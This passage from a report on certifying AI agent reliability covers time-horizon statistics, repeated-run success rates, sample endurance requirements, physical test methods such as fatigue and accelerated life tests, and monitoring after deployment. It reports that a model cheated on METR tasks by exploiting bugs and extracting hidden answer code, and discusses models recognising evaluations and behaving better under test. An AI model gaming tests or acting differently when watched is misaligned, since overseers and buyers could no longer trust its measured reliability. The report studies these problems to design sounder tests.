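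Neither analysis used data on when an agent failed during a run. METR's data record whether each run succeeded, and the results for longer and shorter times come from different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, November 2026) proves that a curve built from such data cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. This is not the Zhao who worked on Bayesian tests of driving.

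Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent completes 97% of the easy two-hour tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 73% overall. At eight hours it completes 87% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. A single constant hazard that gave 73% at two hours would give only 29% at eight. The overall hazard seems to fall because nearly all of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

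Zhao's proof shows that the hazard within each task could even be rising. In its model, each task has its own multiplier on the hazard, and the mix of multipliers is the same at every task length. A log-logistic curve with slope β could then come from tasks with any Weibull shape k of at least β. A slope of 0.8 is compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2).

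We can be sure of the direction only if the slope is above 1, because k must then be above 1 too. The slope is above 1 if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so these figures aren't enough to determine the direction.

### What a second run can show

Running each task twice provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long run is more dangerous than the first hour of a new one, so the two short runs are safer. In Zhao's model, the probability that both runs succeed, or pass^2, is

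pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

For the agent with a 10-hour horizon, the length at which both runs succeed half of the time would be 7.1 hours if k is 2, 5 hours if k is 1, and 4.2 hours if k is 0.8. The single-run curve would be the same in all three cases.

Zhao applied this to two overlapping sets of METR data, in which agents had attempted many tasks several times. A falling hazard would make 1/k greater than 1, but no model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. For the five strongest models in the older data, the whole interval was below 1, which points to a rising hazard. The estimate for GPT-5, for example, was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

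The newer data are less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could analyse in the same way had intervals below 1. In a separate check that used only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts, none of the ten strong models had an interval below 1.

The reanalysis also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm.

- Apart from the difficulty of the task, runs must be independent. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, the hazard will wrongly seem to rise. Zhao reduced this risk by comparing runs from different batches, but some faults could affect several batches.
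- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to repeat in a way that distorts this mix.
- The single-run curve must be log-logistic.
- A two-hour task must behave like the first two hours of a longer task. If it doesn't, a k above 1 may only mean that tasks become harder for the agent faster than human time suggests.

METR's data include each task at only one length, so they can't be used to test the last assumption. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly.

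The proof follows from older results in survival analysis and is better supported than the reanalysis. It removes the main evidence that the hazard rate falls over time, but does not show that the rate rises. A regulator therefore currently has no good reason to assume that an agent that has run for an hour without failing will be safer in its second hour.

### Several successes in a row

Many users need more than two successes. An agent that prepares a company's monthly payroll has to succeed 12 times a year. If runs are independent, pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a given task.

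Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance of k successes in a row. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, this method puts the chance of four successes in a row at 0.75⁴, or 32%. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of four runs in which every run succeeded. Eight runs form 70 possible groups of four, and 15 of these contain only successes, so the estimate is 21%.

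According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to compare models' 50% horizons for succeeding once and for succeeding four times in a row. On average across models, the horizon for four successes was shorter by a factor of 2.33 in the older data and 2.39 in the newer data. At the newer ratio, a 10-hour horizon would shrink to about 4.2 hours.

The gap would be much larger if every task of the same length were equally hard for the agent. With a log-logistic slope of 0.8, the horizon for four successes would be only 1.25 hours. But repeated runs of a task usually have the same result. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that every run had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

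This makes a requirement for four successes easier to meet than it looks. It also makes trying again a poor fallback.

### Success rates by task duration

Khanal and colleagues measured how success on a single attempt changed with task length, which is the estimated time a person would need. The table shows results for five of their ten models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5 to 30 min | 30 to 120 min | 2 hours or more |
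|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Average of ten models | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest, so a test with short tasks could lead a buyer to choose the wrong model for long ones. The average score stopped falling after 30 to 120 minutes, and Llama 3.3 70B did better on the longest tasks than on those of medium length. An agent that passes at two hours might therefore fail a test with shorter tasks.

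Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. For Qwen3 30B, they treated a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks. The model succeeded on 76% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on the longer ones, but it achieved only 22%. However, the short tasks took a person at most five minutes. If an hour-long task counts as 12 of those, a constant hazard predicts 4%, far below the 22% achieved. The same results can suggest a rising or a falling hazard, depending on the unit of length.

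The time a person needs for a task can be a poor measure of its length for an agent. In one benchmark, document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that took a person about as long needed 15 to 25. A requirement should therefore state both the human time and the number of tool calls.

The study also recorded the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed even the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that agents persist in their early mistakes. It could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start, the explanation that Zhao's reanalysis could not rule out.

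### When the definition of failure decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

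| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a regulator required a 50% horizon of at least 24 hours, the model would miss the threshold under the first scoring rule and exceed it under the other two. If the regulator also required the lower end of the interval to be above 10 hours, the model would still pass when METR left the runs out.

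METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, and certification tests should too. A company that asks an agent to fix its software wants working software, not rigged tests. This rule may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating is worse for certification, because in this case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

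METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A requirement therefore has to specify the wording, or a developer could reduce the measured cheating rate by adding a warning that ordinary users would never write.

A requirement also needs a rule for runs that never finish. In a pilot test by Khanal and colleagues, three models used up their daily allowance of requests after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. In the main study, the test software stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or made the same tool call three times within six steps. Such limits are reasonable, but a requirement has to state them because they are part of the definition of failure.

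### Which tasks, and whose time?

A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and test software in January, the measured horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's new collection took a person eight hours or more. Even if an agent completed all 31, the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate would be 91%, so these tasks could not show that an agent meets a requirement of 99% success.

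The choice of statistical analysis affects the estimates more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The human times are also uncertain. For most tasks, METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 analysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of improvement from model to model, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better for following progress than for deciding whether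 one product passes.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential for some capabilities, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A certificate based on tasks that software can mark shouldn't cover work that needs judgement, however long the tasks are.

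Everyday work may also be harder than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that, in OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon on the company's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This comparison tests the extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but it is still a good reason to draw the test tasks from the work the agent will do.

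### A sample endurance requirement

The following requirement is for an imaginary agent that checks a company's invoices against its accounts and remembers information between sessions. The numbers are examples, and an authority would set the actual ones according to the harm a failure could cause.

| Element | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Task set | 100 tasks drawn at random from real invoice work, none of which the developer has seen |
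| Duration | Each task takes a skilled person between 90 minutes and two hours, timed on real attempts, and needs 20 to 60 tool calls |
| Failure | A wrong result, a forbidden action, cheating or an unfinished run |
| Number of runs (k) | Four for each task |
| Success floor | All four runs succeed on at least 90% of tasks |
| Confidence | 95%, so at most four of the 100 tasks may include a failed run |
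| Reset rule | The operator resets the agent after every 50 sessions, and the floor applies both just before and just after a reset |

The confidence clause follows from the binomial distribution. An agent that only just misses the 90% floor has a 2.4% chance of passing with four or fewer failed tasks. If the authority allowed five failures, the chance would be 5.8%, which is too high for 95% confidence. An agent that can complete 97% of tasks four times in a row has an 82% chance of passing. It has to pass both before and after a reset, so its overall chance is about 67% if the two results are independent. A maker can improve that chance by using a larger sample or a better agent.

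Each task counts once, so the similarity between its four runs doesn't matter, but the 100 tasks must still be independent of each other.

The range of durations is narrow for a reason. If the tasks took anywhere from five minutes to two hours, good results on the short ones could hide failures on the long ones, as with the glucose sensor's last few days. The certificate would apply only to tasks of 90 minutes to two hours, and the maker would need further tests to certify the system for other lengths.

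This requirement is demanding. The earlier example agent, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a log-logistic slope of 0.8, would complete a two-hour task 78% of the time. If the average gap that Merlet Echavarría found also applies at this length, the agent would succeed four times in a row on only about 65% of such tasks. It would fail the requirement even though its 50% horizon is five times as long as the tasks.

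To test the reset rule, the assessor has an agent do 50 sessions of ordinary work and then makes eight identical copies of it. Four copies attempt the test task as they are, and the other four attempt it after a reset. Each attempt needs a separate copy because an agent with a memory could learn from earlier attempts. Each of the 100 tasks also needs its own 50-session history, because a single unlucky history could decide the whole result. The complete test therefore takes 5,000 sessions of preparation and 800 test runs.

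The requirement has to define a reset exactly, for example as a new session with the memory restored to its certified starting state. Testing the agent after a reset, rather than testing an unused copy, would show whether the reset restores its performance. A new model, prompt or tool would not count as a reset, because Pan and colleagues are right that such changes require new evidence.

If an agent passed just after a reset but failed after 50 sessions, the maker could apply again with a shorter interval between resets, such as 20 sessions. The assessor would need new tasks and new histories for that test. Otherwise the maker could keep trying different intervals on the same data until one passed by chance.

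## Which physical test methods carry over to AI?

Testing an agent after 50 sessions of ordinary work resembles an aircraft-engine test in which the engine runs for many hours before inspection. Engineers have several methods for testing products that wear out, and each relies on an assumption about how the product fails. The table compares six of these methods with their closest AI counterparts.

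| Physical method | Assumption that makes it valid | Closest AI test | Does the assumption hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue test | Every load cycle leaves damage | Repeat tasks at a fixed difficulty until one fails | Not if the weights are frozen and the context is empty at the start of each task |
| Miner's rule | Damage adds up, whatever the order of the loads | Add up the load from past sessions | Partly, for context or memory that builds up |
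| Accelerated life test | A known law converts life under harsh conditions to normal life | Test on harsher inputs and convert the result | No, because there is no such law |
| Environmental test | The laboratory reproduces the conditions of use | Add fog, noise or tool faults | Yes, if the simulated conditions are realistic |
| Proof test | A unit that survives a high load will survive lower ones | Give the system a very hard task | Rarely, because "harder" has no single scale |
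| Endurance run | The run is as severe as service, and an inspection reveals wear | Test an agent after many sessions | Partly, because a tester can inspect the memory |

### Fatigue tests and the S–N curve

Metal can break under a repeated load that it would easily survive once. In a fatigue test, a machine repeatedly bends or stretches a specimen at a fixed stress. Small cracks form and grow, and the tester counts the cycles until the specimen breaks. An S–N curve plots the stress (S) against the number of cycles to failure (N). Specimens vary, so each curve shows the number of cycles by which a stated share of them, such as 5%, has broken.

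*Survival probability of structures under fatigue* (Cartiaux, Legoll and colleagues, 2024) uses a 5% curve from Eurocode 3, the European design standard for steel structures. In the upper part of this curve, life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress. A joint with a life of two million cycles at 80 megapascals therefore has a life of 250,000 cycles at 160.

Some specimens are still intact when a test ends. Engineers call these runouts. *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (Meeker, Escobar and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of carbon-fibre panels with 25 specimens at each of five stress levels. At the two lowest levels, ten specimens were runouts. A runout shows only that the specimen's life is longer than the test, but leaving it out would make the product look worse than it is. Meeker and colleagues complain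 that many engineers still ignore or mishandle runouts, and that current standards recommend statistical methods from the 1940s to the 1960s.

The correct way to handle runouts also works for AI. Suppose a tester runs ten agents for up to 100 sessions each. Six fail, after 20 sessions on average, and the other four are still working at the end. Leaving out those four would give an average life of 20 sessions. If the failure rate is constant, the right estimate of average life is the total number of sessions divided by the number of failures, which is 520/6, or about 87 sessions. An agent is a runout only if it was still working properly when the tester stopped it, so an agent stuck in a loop counts as a failure.

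The S–N curve itself is less useful. Each cycle brings a metal specimen closer to breaking, but a model with frozen weights and an empty context starts every task in the same state. If it fails 1% of tasks at a given difficulty, its average "life" at that difficulty is 100 tasks, but it is no closer to failure after 99 tasks than after one. The curve would only show the failure rate at each difficulty in a different form.

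Microscopic flaws differ from one piece of steel to the next, so testing 25 specimens shows how much the product varies. But copies of a model have identical weights, so a tester has to vary the tasks instead, and also the agent's history if it has a memory.

### Adding up damage with Miner's rule

Most parts in service experience varying stress. Miner's rule adds up the damage by assuming that each cycle at a stress with a life of N cycles uses 1/N of the part's life:

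damage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n is the number of cycles at each stress, and the part reaches the end of its life when the sum reaches 1. For example, if a part has a life of 100,000 cycles at one stress, 10,000 cycles use 0.1 of its life and another 50,000 use 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 would allow 40,000 more cycles at that stress, or 8,000 at a harsher stress with a life of 20,000.

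Miner's sum does not measure how much of its life an agent has used up if the agent's context is cleared between tasks. Suppose the agent fails 1% of its tasks at random, which gives it an average life of 100 tasks. After 60 tasks, the sum would be 0.6, which is the expected number of failures in 60 tasks. But the agent begins the next task in the same state as the first, so its expected remaining life is still 100 tasks. The sum reaches 1 after 100 tasks, and the agent has a 37% chance of completing all of them without a failure. Retiring it at that point would replace it with an identical agent.

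The rule partly fits accumulated memory. In the simplest case, every session adds tokens to a growing context, the order of sessions doesn't affect the total, and the space runs out at a fixed limit. In AgingBench, 50 sessions used about 95% of GPT-4o mini's context limit.

Stored facts can also build up until searches often return the wrong ones. Suppose an agent's accuracy would fall to the required minimum after 100 ordinary sessions, or after 25 sessions about customers with very similar names. After 50 ordinary sessions and ten of the difficult ones, the sum would be 50/100 + 10/25, or 0.9, so the operator should reset the agent soon.

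This is a hypothesis about how memory degrades, and there are reasons to doubt it. A session that changes a customer's address can cause an outdated answer only if the agent has already stored the old address, so the order of sessions matters. A memory system can also lose a fact suddenly, as when the software in AgingBench cut off the end of a summary. An assessor could test the rule by giving copies of an agent the same sessions in different orders. If the copies performed differently, the sum would be a poor guide to when the agent needs a reset. Unlike the damage in a cracked bracket, the sum would also return to zero after a reset.

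Even for steel, engineers can overestimate the life of a structure if they calculate the damage in each part separately. Cartiaux and colleagues divided an industrial crane into eight zones and used sensor data from 912 days to calculate the damage in each. Engineers commonly take the shortest life of any zone as the life of the crane, which in this case was more than twice the crane's actual calculated life. A zone's life is the time by which it has a 5% chance of failing. If all eight zones had a 5% chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the crane would have a 34% chance of failing. Engineers could make the same mistake with an AI agent whose model, search tool and memory can each fail, because the agent is usually less reliable than its least reliable part.

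### Accelerated life tests and the Arrhenius law

Makers often can't wait for a product to fail under normal conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose maker may have only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. In an accelerated life test, the maker uses heat, voltage or another stress to make the components fail sooner, then calculates how long they would last in normal use.

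For heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius law, which describes how much faster a chemical reaction runs at a higher temperature. It gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

acceleration factor = exp[E × (11,605/T₁ − 11,605/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy in electronvolts, roughly the energy that molecules need to react. Escobar and Meeker describe an electrical part held together with adhesive, which normally runs at 50 °C. Experience suggested that E was between 0.4 and 0.6, so a test at 120 °C would speed up ageing by a factor of 12.9 to 46.4. A test of 1,000 hours could therefore represent 1.5 to 5.3 years of use.

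The law works only if heat speeds up the same process that causes failures in normal use. In one test of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at 130 °C and a high current. When engineers included those results, they calculated physically impossible lifetimes. Escobar and Meeker also cite the reliability specialist Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but warned that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

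The formula used to estimate lifetime from test results can matter as much as the data. In a test of springs, analysts estimated that 90% would last more than 900 million cycles using one formula relating life to compression, but only 84 million using another. The first formula fit the data better, but the data couldn't rule out the second, so engineers relied on experience with similar springs to judge which was more plausible.

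AI has no equivalent of the Arrhenius law and not much experience of this kind. If a vision model misses 5% of vehicles in images with heavy electronic noise, no established formula converts that into a failure rate for normal images. A tester could measure the failure rate at several noise levels and extend the curve to zero noise, but failures in clear images might have a different cause. For example, the model might miss every tractor even in clear images, while the curve predicts almost no failures.

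Developers also replace an AI model before they can learn much about it. They may release a new model within months, and a formula that fitted the old model might not fit the new one. A steelmaker who changes an alloy needs a new S–N curve too, but engineers can then use that curve for decades.

### Measuring decline before failure

A related method, the degradation test, carries over better because the tester measures performance repeatedly instead of waiting for a failure. *Reliability Analysis of Polymeric Materials* (King, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a light-emitting diode, which a maker might count as failed when its brightness falls to 60% of the original level. The tester measures the brightness at intervals and estimates when it will reach that level.

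A minimum performance requirement for an agent has the same kind of threshold. A tester could measure an agent's accuracy after every ten sessions to find when it falls below 90%. Some materials tests destroy the specimen, because breaking a piece of plastic may be the only way to find out how strong it is. The tester can avoid this problem with an agent by testing a copy each time.

The tester should continue until performance has crossed the threshold. King and colleagues recommend this for the traditional industry method, which fits a flexible curve that is unreliable beyond the data. The advice also suits AI, because performance can drop suddenly, as it did in Mittal's 16-step chains.

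### Environmental and proof tests

In an environmental test, a maker exposes a product to conditions such as heat, damp, dust or vibration, and checks that it still works. An AI system's cameras and computers need these tests like any other hardware, and the method also suits the software. A tester can add fog to images, give an agent a document with missing pages, or make one of its tools stop responding. The result applies to the tested conditions, so the tester doesn't need a law that converts it to other conditions.

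The simulated conditions have to be realistic. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Fremont and colleagues that repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. The track results matched the simulation in 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. A simulator like this is useful for finding dangerous situations, but if about 7% of its safe results are wrong, it isn't enough on its own to show that a vehicle avoids 99.9% of collisions.

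A proof test applies one load that is higher than any the product should meet in use. For example, a maker might fill a pressure vessel with water and raise the pressure to 1.3 times the vessel's working pressure. If the vessel holds and the test doesn't weaken it, it should also hold at normal pressure. The test is cheap enough for a maker to run on every vessel, and the maker doesn't need to know how often vessels fail.

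A pressure test works because a vessel that holds at 13 bar will also hold at 10. AI tasks can seldom be ranked this way, and agents sometimes do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. An accounting agent might reconcile a thousand ordinary invoices correctly but make a mistake on one in an unfamiliar currency.

Proof tests make more sense if the tester changes only one measurable quantity. If a model recognises a pedestrian in an image with thick fog added, it will probably recognise the same pedestrian in thinner fog. The tester should still check several levels of fog, since a neural network won't necessarily perform better as an image gets clearer.

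### Endurance runs

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new type of turbine engine, the engine must complete an endurance test of at least 150 hours, with repeated periods at take-off power. The maker then takes the engine apart, and every part must still be fit for service.

The engine endurance test would be very weak as a statistical test. By the zero-failure rule, one engine running for 150 hours without failing shows only that the failure rate is below about 2% per hour. The test is informative for physical reasons, because its schedule includes a lot of running at high power, which wears engines out quickly, and because the inspection can find a worn blade long before it would break.

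An agent can complete an endurance run too, but inspecting it afterwards is harder. The run doesn't change the weights, so examining them would reveal no wear. The agent's memory can change, and a tester can compare the stored notes with the original conversations to find facts that are missing or out of date. This could reveal a problem before it causes a wrong answer. For example, the agent might have lost its note about a customer's allergy, which nobody had asked about yet.

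A long run without failures is much weaker evidence if the tester can't do such an inspection. One agent that works correctly for 150 hours would support the same limit of 2% per hour as the engine, but without the additional evidence from worn parts. The tester would need many independent runs, as in the invoice example, to support a stricter limit.

### Three kinds of acceleration in the SMART framework

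Hong and colleagues considered how to adapt accelerated tests to AI as part of their SMART framework (structure, metrics, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning). They proposed accelerating the use rate, the input data or the operating environment. They noted that speeding up ageing may not make sense for software, because it usually doesn't age.

Use-rate acceleration means using the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it would last about ten months. This assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either rate. The same assumption would be wrong for a toaster that had no time to cool down between slices, because the extra heat could damage it.

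For AI, the assumption often holds. A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent at once, and an agent with an empty context will usually do no worse because others are working at the same time. But sometimes it fails, for example when a shared server slows down and causes tools to time out. Compressing a year's work into one week would also miss changes that happen over a year, such as new tax rules or a redesigned website.

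In an example from Hong and colleagues, driving a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20 finishes the test sooner, but the car still has to cover the same distance. A tester can save much more time by leaving out uneventful driving. If the robotaxi meets a cyclist on a collision course once every five hours, the 2,995 encounters needed to support a 0.1% limit would take about 15,000 hours on ordinary roads. They would take 50 hours on a test track with one encounter a minute.

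The acceleration factor here is 300. It comes from counting how often the taxi meets cyclists on the road, which doesn't require knowing why the taxi fails. But the encounters on the track must have the same mix of speeds, distances and weather as real ones, or the tester has to adjust for the difference.

Input-data acceleration means testing on inputs that are more likely to cause errors. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest testing face recognition on identical twins. If a system confuses twins in 20% of comparisons, and one comparison in 1,000 involves twins, then twins add 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate. Converting the test result to an overall error rate again requires knowing how often the difficult case occurs. This is hard to estimate for deliberate attacks, because attackers can choose when to strike and will repeat whatever works.

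Environment acceleration exposes the system to conditions outside its training data, such as unusual weather or a change in a database's format. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest corrupting the memory, planting misleading content and crashing components. They cite experiments in which Tan and colleagues disrupted the connections between agents and the services they used. Reliability depended on both the model and the software around it, so a tester should run such tests on the complete agent.

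### An accelerated test of an image classifier

Pan and colleagues summarise a laboratory experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who applied input-data acceleration to a neural network that sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. Faddi's team altered the photographs with two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps.

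The researchers varied the size of the shift and the mix of the two attacks, much as a physical test varies temperature. They counted the wrong labels at chosen levels, retrained the classifier and measured it again. They then fitted a reliability growth model, which matched the results better when it included the size of the shift, the mix of attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Accuracy could fall under attack and recover with retraining.

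The experiment shows that testers can vary stress on an AI model in a planned way and describe the results with established statistical methods. A single accuracy score would have hidden the fall and recovery. But the experiment differs from an accelerated life test. Retraining changed the classifier during the test, so the results apply to a process of testing and repair, not one finished model. The results also don't show how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use, because normal photographs don't contain changes calculated to mislead it.

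The experiment also tested only a classifier with no memory, tools or permissions, so it can't show how an agent would behave under stress. Pan and colleagues say that most recent experiments on agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers created, and that these experiments can't be used to estimate failure rates until field data confirm their results.

### Faults that every copy shares

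Engineers often protect against failure by installing a spare. If two pumps each have a 5% chance of failing when needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail only 0.25% of the time. But two copies of an AI model can easily fail on the same inputs. If each copy had a 5% chance of failing and they always failed together, the chance that both failed would still be 5%, and the second copy would add no protection. Pan and colleagues report that agents with the same underlying model strongly tend to fail together, so an assessor can't simply multiply their failure rates.

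Shared faults also remove an early warning that operators of physical products rely on. Fatigue cracks appear at different times in different aircraft, so an airline that finds one can inspect its other aircraft before they fail. But cars running the same driving model could all start making the same mistake on the same day.

### Systems that recognise a test

Language models can often recognise a test, which a metal specimen can't. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. If a model also behaved better whenever it recognised a test, its results would be as misleading as the emissions test results of Volkswagen's diesel cars, even if nobody had designed it to cheat.

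A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but the risk is probably higher in accelerated tests than in others because they pack many rare problems into a short time. An invoice agent that meets a corrupted file, a fake payment request and a broken tool within ten minutes could reasonably infer that it is being tested. An assessor can reduce this risk by spreading the problems over many sessions of ordinary work, but this makes the test longer.

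### What harsh tests can still show

A harsh test can be useful even if engineers can't use its result to predict performance in normal use. Escobar and Meeker distinguish quantitative accelerated tests, which predict a product's life, from qualitative ones, which expose weaknesses. In a qualitative test, engineers might shake a device while heating and cooling it until something breaks. They then find the cause, decide whether it could occur in normal use, and change the design if it could. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to predict field performance from such a test.

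The same approach works for AI. Suppose a tester interrupts an invoice agent during a payment, and the agent pays the supplier again when it restarts. The developer can add a check for duplicate payments without knowing how often interruptions happen. But developers need to judge which failures are realistic. Escobar and Meeker mention a manufacturer that spent a lot of money removing a fault that would never have occurred in use.

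Stress tests can also compare versions. Suppose two versions of an agent attempt the same 200 difficult tasks. The old version fails 30 and the new one fails 12. Both fail eight of the same tasks, so their results differ on 26, and the new version succeeds on 22 of those. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 1,900 comparisons. The new version is therefore better at tasks like these, but it could still be worse at ordinary ones, so the tester should compare the versions on both.

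A regulator can also avoid the conversion by setting the minimum for the stressed condition itself. For example, it could require an agent to detect at least 95% of duplicate invoices after losing its connection halfway through a task. The assessor would interrupt the agent in every test and compare its detection rate directly with the minimum. This would ensure that the agent handles a known danger reasonably well whenever it arises, but it wouldn't limit the number of duplicate payments in a year.

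## How is a certified minimum kept after deployment?

To keep a certified system above its minimum, the operator needs a way to detect degradation, a fallback for when the system can't continue safely, and a rule for when the certificate lapses. Suppose an assessor certifies an invoice agent that gets 5% of invoices wrong, under a requirement that allows 10%. The operator has to notice if the error rate reaches 10%, stop wrong payments from going out, and know whether the agent may keep working.

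### Detecting a rise in errors

After deployment, the operator can use sequential testing, adding up the evidence from case to case and acting only when the total reaches a threshold. If the operator instead repeated the certification test every week, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of tests would have a 93% chance of at least one, even if the agent hadn't changed.

A common version is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The operator keeps a score that starts at 1. A wrong answer is twice as likely at an error rate of 10% as at 5%, so each wrong answer doubles the score. A right answer is slightly less likely at 10%, so each one multiplies the score by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Whenever the score would drop below 1, the operator sets it back to 1, because a long period of good performance could otherwise hide a later decline.

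The table shows the trade between false alarms and delay. The figures are approximate averages for independent cases.

| Alarm threshold | Cases between false alarms, at 5% errors | Cases needed to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 100 | 7,200 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 75,000 | 300 |

If the operator checks 100 invoices a day, a threshold of 1,000 is a good choice. It gives a false alarm about every two years and detects the rise in three days. If the operator can check only five a day, the same threshold takes 60 days to detect the rise, and a threshold of 100 takes 38.

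Smaller declines take longer to detect. With a threshold of 100, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% would take about 750 cases. The agent would still meet its requirement at 7%, so an alarm is a reason to retest it and doesn't prove a breach. Errors can also come in clusters. Ten errors in a row on one supplier's invoices would multiply the score by 1,024, even if they all had the same cause.

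### Late and missing answers

The CUSUM works only if the operator knows which answers were wrong. Suppose the operator relies on suppliers, who report wrong payments after 60 days. At 100 invoices a day and a threshold of 100, the alarm would come about 62 days after the error rate rose, when the agent had made roughly 620 errors. If the operator counted every payment without a complaint as correct, the latest two months would always look the best. It is fairer to compare payments of the same age, for example by the share that suppliers dispute within 60 days.

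The correct answer is never learned for some cases, which can make a worse model hard to distinguish from a change in the patients. Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are sick, and refers 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy to a specialist, for a total of 1,800 referrals. If it begins to catch only 70% of the sick, it refers 1,600 patients, and the specialist finds the disease in 700 of them. If the model is unchanged but only 750 patients are sick, it also refers 1,600, and the specialist finds the disease in 675.

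A clinic that examines only the referred patients could hardly distinguish these two cases, even though the model misses 300 sick patients in the first and 75 in the second. If the clinic also examined 500 randomly chosen patients whom the model had cleared, it would find about 18 sick people in the first case and four or five in the second.

Operators can also watch signals that don't require knowing the correct answers. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the inputs, tool errors, unusual sequences of tool calls, and how often an agent abstains or a person overrides it. These signals arrive quickly, but they can change when accuracy hasn't, or stay the same when it falls. The operator therefore needs a random sample of requests with known correct answers, and a small sample may not be enough. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which had the correct answers to 5% of requests, usually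 missed a small change.

Rules for keeping a certified minimum after deployment still lack detail. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) lists monitoring of inputs and outputs among the evidence that aviation AI needs in service. It also finds that practical guidance for this phase is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

### How an automated vehicle stops

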